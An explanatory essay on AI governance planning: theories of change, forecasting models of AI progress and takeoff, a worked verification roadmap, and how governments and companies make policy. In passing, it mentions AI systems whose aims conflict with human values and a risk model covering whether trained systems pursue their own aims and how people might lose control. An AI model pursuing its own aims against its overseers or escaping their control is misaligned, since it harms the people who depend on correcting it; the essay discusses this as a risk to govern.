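# From Models of AI and Politics to Near-Term Roadmaps for AI Governance

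## What a roadmap needs from a theory of change

AI governance is the study and practice of shaping the rules, institutions and norms under which people build and use artificial intelligence, including laws, treaties, company policies, technical standards and professional habits. The field's longer-range work concerns transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society are comparable to or larger than those of the industrial revolution. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, described four ways such systems could bring catastrophe: lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, AI systems whose aims conflict with human values, and competition so severe that everyone gives up what they value to keep pace.

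Most people who take these dangers seriously agree that someone should reduce them, but a ministry or foundation cannot decide what to do this year from that goal alone. A roadmap is a dated, ordered list of actions, each with someone to carry it out and the assumptions it rests on. Each action also needs a reason to come before the other things that the same people could do with the same money. A theory of change connects the goal to the roadmap by explaining how given actions lead, step by step and under stated assumptions, to that long-term goal.

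Dafoe's agenda is the field's usual starting point, and it deliberately stops short of that connection. It sorts research into three clusters: the technical landscape (what AI can do and how fast it advances), AI politics (how firms, governments and publics behave), and ideal governance (which institutions people would choose if they could design them). Dafoe declined to tell readers what to prioritise, because the community had a vast range of work to do and individuals should specialise. A year later, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019) added a fourth area, policy, which translates long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. One proposal in Dafoe's slides is a "windfall clause", under which companies would share profits above some threshold, say a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. The work listed for the clause includes studying whether it is legally permissible,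 who would receive the money and how to roll it out. Before starting a campaign for the clause, a campaigner would want to know whether a company's directors may lawfully sign it.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a theory of change comes from the evaluation of social programmes. *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (Weiss, 1995) examines American community initiatives against poverty, which were so sprawling that their funders could not tell what had worked. Weiss proposed that evaluators first write down, in as much detail as possible, why people expected a programme to succeed, and then collect data on each expectation.

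Weiss's example is a job-training programme based on the theory that disadvantaged young people will find work if they are taught work habits and a skill. She broke this theory into fifteen "micro-steps". Young people have to hear of the programme, sign up and attend regularly. The trainers have to teach well. Jobs with adequate pay have to exist nearby, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay. Each step is plausible, but if each had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, all fifteen would succeed only about one time in five. Weiss reported that the best programmes raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. One in San Diego won praise as a great success for a gain of about 6 per cent after two years, some of which had faded by the fifth.

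Writing the steps down also exposes rival explanations. If young people are out of work because the local economy has few entry-level jobs, training is the wrong remedy, however good it is. Weiss concluded that all policy is, in a sense, theory, because it amounts to the claim that if we do A, B will follow.

*Theory of Change Technical Papers* (Taplin, Clark and colleagues, 2013) gives what has become a standard definition. Planners define a long-term goal and then map backwards to its preconditions, the changes that must happen earlier for the goal to be possible. They choose activities last. Taplin and colleagues contrast this with "so-that" reasoning, in which a group starts from something it already wants to do. For example, without asking what a policy change would require, a group might seek press coverage of uninsured children so that the public notices, so that politicians take an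 interest, so that policy changes, so that more children have insurance.

Two of their rules carry over well to AI. An outcome should describe a changed condition in the world, such as "all children are immunised", rather than an action, such as "immunise children". It should also have an indicator specifying who will change, how many of them, by how much and by when, as in "eighty percent of fourth graders will read at grade level" by the end of a programme's second year. If the plan then misses its targets, planners can ask whether people failed to carry it out as written, an assumption was false or became false, or the theory lacked a necessary step. These failures call for different responses, and planners can't tell them apart without a written theory.

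There is little evidence that using a theory of change improves results. Taplin and colleagues say failure is almost guaranteed without a clear model of change, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. Weiss was more careful, and noted that evaluators had completed only a few large studies of this type. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published cases and found that the evaluators did not always make clear how their data bore on the programme's theory, although in at least one case the method had identified components that the programme did not need. AI governance is also harder to study than job training, since nobody can run repeated controlled trials of the arrival of transformative AI. The field can still state its assumptions openly so that others can challenge them.

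### Strategic clarity

Open Philanthropy's experience shows how the lack of a theory of change can hamper a funder. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021) reports that the large American foundation had struggled since about 2015 to find enough AI governance grants worth making. This was partly because of a shortage of people, and partly because the funders lacked the "strategic clarity" to know which intermediate goals would help, or even which would do more good than harm. Muehlhauser, who led this grantmaking, had spent hundreds of hours on the question with other veterans of the field and found very little consensus, including on whether faster AI progress makes catastrophe more or less likely. Muehlhauser therefore advised individuals to build skills, credibility and useful positions while waiting for more clarity. This is a reasonable hedge, but it doesn't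 help anyone decide which bill to support.

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck. The survey went to 229 people with knowledge of the field in late 2022 and asked for their views on 53 candidate goals.

In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Maas (2022) made this lack the subject of a series. Maas defines strategic clarity as having a grounded theory of change that yields a clear roadmap. This requires a detailed account of the problem's parameters, an understanding of the available options, and a theory for choosing among those options given the parameters. Maas sorts the field's research into four orders of work. The first three each address one of these requirements, and the fourth compares the results.

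| Order of work | What it supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First | The parameters of the problem | When transformative AI might arrive; how it could cause disaster; how governments perceive it |
| Second | The available options | Export controls, treaties, company policies; which actors are worth influencing |
| Third | A theory for choosing among options | One researcher's account of what success looks like and which actions lead there |
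| Fourth | A comparison of such theories | Where two accounts conflict, and on which assumptions |

A planner can do a lot of work of the first two orders without getting closer to a decision. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 isn't enough to choose a policy, and neither is a catalogue of forty policy tools. But the planner can use the forecast to rule out tools that take six years to build. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI governance*, Maas's later review of the literature, follows much the same scheme, covering problems, options and proposals in turn.

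Maas distinguishes clarity from strategic consensus and strategic coherence. Consensus means that nearly everyone in a community shares the same theory of change and roadmap. Coherence means that different groups' actions do not seriously undermine one another, even if their roadmaps differ. A community can also reach consensus on a bad plan. Muehlhauser likewise held that a funder can have enough clarity to spend large sums without expert agreement, though the two probably go together. A community may not need consensus, but it does need at least one theory of change clear enough to act on.

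Coherence can fail when people pursue conflicting strategies. Among the fifteen perspectives that Maas lists, the "anticipatory" one favours writing laws today for future AI, so its holders want to talk openly with politicians about systems that match or exceed human abilities. Some holders of the "path-setting" view, who hope to set good precedents through rules for present-day AI, would rather avoid the subject. If both groups talk to the same legislator, each may undermine the other's work. Weiss described the same problem in a preschool, where a teacher gives children unconditional affection but the supervisor wants them to earn approval by learning their numbers.

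Some scholars doubt that anyone should plan from long-range accounts of AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that governance should derive its principles from observed outcomes rather than from speculative scenarios. This objection has force against plans whose steps all lie in the future, because no observed outcome can correct them. But the evidence will sometimes come too late. Dafoe listed irreversible achievements among the properties that make AI hard to govern, and waiting to observe a mistake is a poor policy when the mistake is permanent. A theory of change can partly answer the objection if people can observe whether its early steps succeed or fail.

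### Models with gears

Maas asks for a "gears-level" account of the problem. The phrase comes from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, whose *Gears-Level* entry traces it to Valentine (2017), in *Gears in understanding*. Valentine pictures a closed box with a gear sticking out at each end. If someone turns the left gear anticlockwise, an observer can't tell which way the right one will turn, and can at best trust a friend who has looked inside. With the lid off, the observer can follow the teeth from gear to gear and work out the answer, whatever the friend reports.

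A gears-level model shows which parts cause which effects, so one can work out what follows if a part changes. Valentine offers three tests. If the model turned out to be wrong, how much would that reveal about where it was wrong? Does it make sense to imagine the model being right while one of its variables had a different value? Could someone who forgot one of the values work it out from the rest?

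*Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (Wentworth, 2019) gives an everyday example. Manioc is a starchy root that some South American peoples prepared by a long and apparently pointless routine. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the routine, and people who ate a lot of it over the years fell ill. The South Americans knew a correlation, that people who followed the routine stayed well. The mechanism is that the routine leaches out the cyanide in manioc. Someone who knows only the correlation has to copy every step, but someone who knows the mechanism can drop the useless steps, test a new recipe, check a single dish for cyanide or breed a safer plant. Still, the Portuguese would have done better to keep the routine, even though nobody could explain it.

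Mechanisms matter in policy because a new policy changes the behaviour of the people under it. In almost a century of data, unemployment was low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by printing money. The economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps modelled individual workers and firms and predicted that the pattern would break once people came to expect the inflation. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. A planner in AI governance can make the same mistake. Suppose that companies have signed every voluntary safety pledge so far. That is little evidence that a company would sign a pledge that made it lose its lead over a rival. If the planner's model is that companies sign to head off legislation, the planner can at least predict that they will stop signing when the threat of legislation fades.

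Such models take a lot of work to build. Wentworth compares them to capital investments, which cost a lot at the start and pay off through repeated use. A start-up with six months of money left should try things and keep what works. The same reasoning applies to governance, where a detailed model of how the American Congress handles technology bills, for example, is worth building if it will inform many decisions and be ready in time for them. Valentine adds that a model can have gears, in that its parts fit together tightly, and still be false. A false model of this kind will tend to fail in a place that someone can find.

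### One goal worked through

The table below gives an example of the steps from a goal to an action. The example is about verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement about AI. Someone with different assumptions would choose different steps.

| Level | Content | Assumption linking it to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Developers build AI systems above an agreed level of danger only within limits that the major AI powers accept, and the limits last | |
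| Precondition | The United States and China can each detect a serious breach by the other in time to respond | Neither government will keep to limits that it cannot check |
| Precondition | Inspectors can establish what a large data centre's chips have been computing without learning the operator's secrets | Dangerous systems need large data centres, and operators will refuse checks that leak their designs |
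| Precondition | Engineers have tried the method at full scale against a team whose job is to cheat it | Negotiators will not rely on a method that exists only on paper |
| Action | By March 2027 a named public funder signs contracts with one data-centre operator, one engineering team and one team of cheaters, with results due in December 2027 | The three can get the access they need, and nine months is enough |

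Vague plans usually stop at the second row. "Establish international verification" sounds like an action, but no official could begin it tomorrow. Other plans start from the bottom, with a workshop or a report, and get no further than "raise awareness". Both kinds of plan lack the third and fourth rows, a gap that Taplin and colleagues call a "missing middle". They recommend drawing an "accountability ceiling", a line above which an organisation is not accountable for the result. Here the line would run beneath the second row. The funder can be held accountable for a tested method, with an indicator such as "the method exposes nine out of ten concealed training runs by December 2027", but not for what the US and Chinese governments do with it.

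Whether the trial is worth funding depends on the assumptions in the right-hand column. If developers could train dangerous systems on many small, scattered clusters of chips, a method that works in large data centres would not protect anyone, and the money should go elsewhere. If both governments would settle for satellite pictures and informers, the trial would be unnecessary. The reason to run it first is that a full-scale test takes most of a year, and diplomats cannot shorten it once talks have begun. The chain is also only one part of a full theory of change. Being able to check an agreement does not give governments a reason to sign one, so a complete plan would also need to cover their motives and how the agreement would be enforced.

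### A checklist

Taplin and colleagues judge a finished theory by whether it is plausible, feasible and testable. Alexander (2023), in *Nailing the basics*, a guide for people who write and review such theories, adds that a reader should be able to see who acts at each step and how confident the planner is in it. The case for treating policies as provisional, with revision and rollback built in from the outset, comes from *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), where the reasoning is that early interventions can lock a system onto a path that later rules struggle to correct. Together with Maas's ingredients, these demands give a list that a planner can hold against any proposal. An adequate theory of change contains:

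- an end state definite enough for people to agree on whether the world has reached it;
- the preconditions in order, which together would be sufficient, with no leap between them;
- a mechanism for every link, showing who responds to what and why;
- the technical and political assumptions behind each link, with the evidence for them and the planner's confidence in them;
- the other options that the planner considered, and the reason this action comes before them;
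- a named actor, the necessary resources and a date for every action;
- a dated indicator for each outcome that the actor answers for;
- the other groups whose work the action could damage;
- a way to change or reverse the action if an assumption fails.

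## Modelling how fast AI advances and what drives it

Anyone who sets a date for an action assumes something about what AI systems will be able to do by then. Forecasters often give a single year for when human-level AI will arrive, which is a poor basis for a plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review separates three dates that forecasters tend to merge: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist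 who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

A planner needs separate dates for the capabilities that matter, such as the ability to automate AI research. The planner also needs the warning time, which is the interval between an observable sign and the danger that follows. If that interval is six months, an emergency law that takes a year to pass would come too late. The gap between leading developers matters because it limits how long the leader can slow down before a rival catches up. In August 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the leading American ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. Finally, a model of AI progress should show where a government or company could intervene, and how much difference that would make. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) polled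 specialists on what the field should study, and making forecasts "action-guiding" was among the highest priorities.

### The feedback loop

Ajeya Cotra published the first influential model of this kind in 2020. It estimated how much computing power, or "compute", it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and gave a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added a feedback loop, in which AI systems take over part of AI research and so bring forward the next generation of systems. As AI Futures Project explains in *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more compute a system would need to do all of them than to do 20 per cent of them. With Davidson's own settings, human-level AI arrived in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since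 improved faster than those settings assumed, and updated settings give the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The loop is easiest to follow in a version with only eight parameters, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The steps are:

1. Multiply compute, C, by software efficiency, S, to get "effective compute". A new algorithm that does the same job with half the compute doubles S.
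2. Effective compute determines f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve: f = σ(v · log(CS/E)). Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steeply the curve rises.
3. Human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so their labour, L, counts as L/(1 − f).
4. Labour and compute together produce research output: R = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ.
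5. Research raises software efficiency at the rate S′ = R · S^(1−β), which increases effective compute and returns the loop to step 2.

The strength of the feedback depends on the exponents. When AI can do 99 per cent of the tasks, researchers have the equivalent of a hundred times as much labour. But they still need compute for their experiments, so with α at 0.2, near the middle of METR's range, research output rises only 2.5 times. The exponent β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, maintaining the same growth rate takes twice as much research output if β is 0.3, the low end of METR's range, and ten times as much if β is 1, the high end.

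With METR's settings, the median simulation reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032. The date depends most on β and v. Moving from 50 to 73 per cent automation could require between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute. The relative weight of labour and compute has little effect on the date, because both grow quickly.

Each variable is also a place where policy could act:

| Part of the loop | Possible intervention | Main limit |
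|---|---|---|
| Compute (C) | Export controls on chips; caps on the size of training runs | Software keeps improving |
| Software efficiency (S) | Security against the theft of algorithms | Slows rivals and leaves the leader's pace unchanged |
| Human labour (L) | Immigration rules for researchers | With a small α, a large change in staff has a small effect |
| Automated share (f) | Reporting on, or limits to, a company's use of AI in its own research | Outsiders cannot easily observe it |

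The equations give a rough estimate of how much a compute freeze would slow AI progress. At METR's starting values, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If every developer's compute stopped growing, effective compute would at first still grow fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale that is 63 per cent of the former pace, so a year's progress would take about 19 months. The slowdown would deepen later, as researchers ran short of compute for experiments. A freeze could allow more time for a negotiation, but it would not stop the software half of the loop.

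### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed current version is the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters and comes from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its main addition to Davidson's structure is to separate coding from "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. AI that codes well lets a company run experiments faster until it runs short of compute, while AI with good research taste gets more out of each experiment.

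The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, ending with the "Automated Coder". At that point, the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The second stage ends with a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which makes human researchers obsolete. The third covers how fast such systems then improve themselves on the way to superintelligence. Forecasters call this rise from human-level to far superhuman ability "takeoff".

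Whether takeoff accelerates by itself depends on which of two exponents, m and β, is larger. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency, S, brings m doublings of research taste while compute and coding stay fixed. Research output is then proportional to S^m. Step 5 divides it by S^β, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). Each improvement therefore makes the next one come sooner if m exceeds β, but progress slows until someone adds compute if β is larger.

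In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published results using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors. If taste was the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed took 20 per cent longer than the last in the median case. In 38 per cent of simulations the doublings got shorter, and in 17 per cent each took at most about 0.7 times as long as the last. Warning time depends heavily on this ratio. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about six and a half years in the median case and less than ten months at a ratio of 0.7. Growth in compute would shorten both times. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland estimated a 30 per cent chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three.

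The model originally predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will take less time than the last, and METR found that changing this one parameter could move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

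*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August revision of the model, therefore added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part of uplift above 1, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. On these estimates, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

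The August version also simulates the leading developer's training run explicitly, so users can estimate the effect of limiting compute. AI Futures Project now gives all its dates on the condition that developers go as fast as technically feasible. For a planner who hopes to slow developers down, the dates therefore describe what happens if the plan fails.

The latest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was advancing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately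 slows development.

The simpler equations offer a check on the figure of 1.7. If AI raised research output that much only by adding labour, it would have to multiply the researchers' labour about fourteenfold with α at 0.2, which means doing 93 per cent of their tasks. Even with α at 0.35, the top of METR's range, it would have to do 78 per cent. METR's settings for January 2026 put the share at 25 to 50 per cent. Either automation has gone much further since then, or AI helps in ways that the equations omit, such as choosing better experiments, or 1.7 is too high. Unlike a bare forecast of "2027", the equations show researchers what to investigate inside the company to find out which explanation is right.

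### Time horizons and the time left for policy

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares the faster recent rate with the long-run rate since 2019, which was a doubling every seven months.

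Suppose a planner wants to know when an AI system will be able to do a working month of software engineering, about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 is a 6.2-fold increase, or about 2.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time needed | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
| 7 months | 18 months | Around June 2028 |

Changing one parameter halves the time available for policy. The verification trial outlined earlier, with contracts in March 2027 and results that December, would finish six months before such systems arrive at the slower rate, but three months after they arrive at the faster one. A planner who takes the faster rate seriously should fund a smaller test that produces results by summer 2027.

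The parameter that strongly affected the date of the Automated Coder has far less effect on when systems reach a time horizon of 167 hours. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, systems would reach that horizon less than a month sooner than if the doubling time stayed constant. If the doubling time kept shrinking at that rate indefinitely, an infinite number of doublings would fit into three years. People who disagree completely about superintelligence can therefore still agree on a plan for the next twelve months.

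The starting point is also uncertain. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, it had measured human working times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The upper bound for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate. An error of that size today would shift the starting point by 1.2 doublings, or more than four months at the current rate.

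A system with a horizon of 167 hours could not yet replace an experienced engineer, though a company could give it many well-defined jobs and check the results. It would fail half the time on tasks that take people 167 hours. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are also self-contained and well specified, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project.

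### Connecting technical questions to risk

These models calculate how fast AI advances but cover little about harm. An influence diagram can connect the two. Each box in the diagram holds an uncertain question or a decision, and an arrow between boxes means that the answer in the first changes the odds in the second. Clarke, Cottier and colleagues built a large one in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2022). It starts with general beliefs about intelligence, then covers the possible technical routes to human-level AI and the speed of improvement afterwards. From there it moves to whether trained systems would pursue aims of their own, which safety research would help, and how people might lose control. The team also put the diagram into software that accepts probabilities.

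An example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 40 per cent chance of happening, and governments have a 10 per cent chance of responding in time if takeoff is fast and a 50 per cent chance if it is slow. Their overall chance of responding in time is 34 per cent. A ministry can take only one of two measures. Drafting emergency powers in advance would raise the chance of a timely response to a fast takeoff from 10 to 30 per cent, while training more officials would raise the chance for a slow one from 50 to 65 per cent. Training adds 9 percentage points overall and the emergency powers add 8, so the ministry should train officials. But if new evidence raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 70 per cent, the emergency powers add 14 points and training adds only 4.5. The speed of takeoff is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would change which plan someone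 prefers, and questions that would not change the ranking can wait until it has been studied.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the probabilities, hundreds of them in a large diagram. Many will be guesses, so people who agree on every arrow can still disagree on the result.

### RAND's three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues group the main disagreements in the field into three cruxes.

**Capability.** People disagree about whether developers can reach human-level AI by scaling up current methods or will need a new kind of system. The RAND review, which went to press early in 2026, recorded a time horizon of nearly five hours. The figure for November was 27 hours, which strengthens the case for scaling, but mainly for work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics,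 where developers can train a model automatically on right and wrong answers.

METR's November tests also covered work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks like these would be the best evidence on whether current methods are confined to checkable work, as sceptics argue. The sceptics' case will be much weaker if models start to design evaluations that METR's staff want to use. If scores on checkable tasks keep rising for another two years and judgement does not improve, the sceptics will have been right about an important limit. Kokotajlo himself lists two plausible obstacles, which are learning continuously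 on the job and learning from as little data as people need.

It is uncertain how soon an AI capability, once it exists, will change the economy through diffusion. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into gains across whole sectors. ChatGPT, however, had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough system might help with its own introduction. Productivity, employment and revenue by industry would be better evidence of economic change than user counts, because people can adopt a tool without producing more.

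Planners can wait for these figures before making some decisions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policy on jobs and education can follow observed economic effects, while safety and security measures should follow capability, since a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. Diffusion also affects the speed of progress. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, includes a second loop in which growth pays for more investment in AI, so slow adoption would eventually reduce spending on compute.

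**Takeoff.** METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far on whether progress will explode or run into limits once AI does much of the research, but it is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be little acceleration to explain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Readers cannot check the basis for this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

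Researchers would need repeated measurements of three things to settle the central question about takeoff: how much AI speeds up research as a whole, how much harder each efficiency gain is than the last, and how quickly AI's research taste improves. AI companies hold nearly all of these data. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies start measuring automation in a standard format now, but expect individual companies to hold back for fear of competitors and regulators. These measurements are among the easier things for a government to require, and the answer to the takeoff question affects almost every later decision.

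### Wide ranges and false confidence

Critics object that the parameters in these models span orders of magnitude, so a modeller can get any date by choosing suitable values. Coding uplift is a fair test of this objection. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The part above 1 is 75 times larger in the survey than in the study. With the other values in the August calculation unchanged, the survey figure gives an Automated Coder in September 2027 and the study figure gives one in spring 2030. The dates are 31 months apart because, under exponential growth, each doubling of the starting value saves only one doubling time.

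So the range is wide but far from unlimited, and for nearly any value in it, a plan that needs three years of preparation should begin at once. The objection does hold for parameters that change the shape of the curve, such as the one that moved the forecast for the Automated Coder by two decades. Modellers can sometimes rely less on such parameters. The August revision gave uplift the most weight because uplift seems to grow more nearly exponentially than time horizon does, and because it is clearer what level of uplift would amount to an Automated Coder. However, uplift is harder to measure.

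A model with 33 parameters and thousands of simulations produces a smooth distribution, and readers may mistake its width for the full uncertainty. The width reflects only uncertainty about the parameters and assumes that the equations are right. In August, AI Futures Project found that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign, but the same few people had chosen the values for all three. Less than three months later, METR published an estimate of acceleration at Anthropic that even the most aggressive of these forecasters' distributions had given less than a 4 per cent chance.

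Agreement between models can mislead in the same way. METR's eight-parameter version leaves out research taste, full automation and time horizon, and still reaches very high automation in the early 2030s, which is some evidence that the date does not depend on those details. But its parameter values came partly from other timelines models, and it keeps the same central loop. If research depends on something that both models leave out, both will be wrong.

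In December 2025, Lifland moved the median date for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors in the model and shortages of data. The adjustment was sensible, but it went in the wrong direction if November's estimates are right. Planners should therefore allow for both earlier and later dates, and be most suspicious of a plan that works only if the date falls near the middle of a forecaster's distribution.

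## Modelling how governments and companies decide

A model of AI progress shows why planners want AI companies to measure how much AI speeds up their research, and roughly how soon they want this done. Planners need a second model, of how governments and companies decide, to work out who has the authority to demand those measurements, why that person would do so, and in which month a proposal would be considered. Without those answers, they have a forecast but don't know what action to take.

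### Actors, levers and pathways

Maas's 2023 literature review for the Institute for Law & AI divides the political side into actors, levers and pathways. Key actors are those whose decisions will significantly shape the results of advanced AI, directly or by influencing other actors. A lever is a tool that an actor can use to shape AI or another actor's choices. A pathway is a way for outsiders to get an actor to use a lever, or not to use it. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government's lever over ASML is its power to refuse export licences. American diplomats who wanted to keep the machines out of China had a pathway to the Dutch government.

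The review lists more than a hundred actors and levers, from shareholders who vote out a chief executive to chips that shut themselves down. A planner choosing among them has to compare ways to reach a particular goal, such as getting American AI companies to report regularly how far AI has automated their research.

| Route | Who has to agree | How it could fail later |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | The companies' leaders | A company stops reporting when a rival gains on it |
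| Presidential order under an existing law | The president | A court blocks it, or the next president revokes it |
| Act of Congress | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house against a veto | The agency in charge lacks the staff to enforce it |
| California law | The state legislature and the governor | Congress overrides it with a federal law |

The presidential route has a precedent. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of the largest models report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) had urged the field to consider, for any proposal, whether the next administration would reverse it.

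Some ways to influence a government or company are easy to plan, such as supplying a ministry with technical information. Employees can also put their warnings in writing, which makes a company more cautious because a court is then more likely to hold it liable. Other ways depend largely on luck. One example in Maas's review is a *Mission: Impossible* film that deepened Biden's concerns about AI before he signed his 2023 executive order on AI.

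### Incentives, veto points and lead times

An actor with the power to intervene may have no reason to use it. Perry and Uuk note that many politicians look no further than the next election and want results before then. Officials may obstruct an honest evaluation of their own programme because a bad result could damage their careers. The investor Michael Burry has proposed an economic motive for Trump. According to 凤凰网's *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026), Burry thinks that building AI infrastructure is sustaining the American economy, so the president cannot risk a slowdown. Burry is a well-known short seller and AI sceptic, so he isn't neutral, but his view implies that Trump will tolerate safeguards that leave construction alone and fight any that slow it.

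Incentives also depend on the kind of policy. Perry and Uuk borrow a classification from the political scientist Theodore Lowi, who argued that each kind of policy creates its own politics. A research grant benefits one group at the general taxpayer's expense and meets little opposition, so a funder could probably pay for a trial of verification methods without much difficulty. A safety standard restricts companies, and the dispute over it mostly involves regulators, experts and business, with the public absent. A basic income moves wealth between classes and would divide the country. Creating a new agency changes the government itself, which threatens existing agencies.

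A veto point is a point in the decision process where someone can stop a proposal. It can block even a government that wants to act. In the late 2000s, the United States wanted to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons with electronic locks, but American law forbade exporting them to a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Veto points also give opponents a chance to bargain, so even a coalition that dominates a field can't dictate the result. Where one person decides, policy moves faster and is easier to reverse.

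Lead times vary widely. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass. Maas's review mentions a treaty on biodiversity in the high seas that took nearly twenty. NASA launched Apollo 8 only 134 days after deciding to send it to the moon, but it already had the authority, the money and most of the equipment.

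If Congress took up an AI bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as the EU did on the AI Act, the bill would become law in 2030. AI Futures Project forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If that forecast is even roughly right, any measure that must be in force by then has to use powers officials already hold or pass through a legislature several times faster than the AI Act did.

### When a proposal can get through

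Legislatures ignore most proposals most of the time, including good ones. The American political scientist John Kingdon explained the exceptions with a theory of "multiple streams", which Perry and Uuk apply to AI. Three things develop more or less independently:

- **Problems.** People come to find some condition intolerable and think that government can and should deal with it. Often a "focusing event", such as a school shooting, draws their attention.
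- **Policies.** Experts, officials and interest groups produce a soup of ideas. The survivors are technically workable, affordable, and compatible with the values of those who must approve them.
- **Politics.** The national mood shifts, campaign groups gain or lose strength, and elections replace the people in charge.

When all three streams meet, a policy window opens, a period in which political conditions allow a proposal to be adopted. Someone still has to connect the streams by presenting a ready proposal as the answer to the problem currently getting attention. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur.

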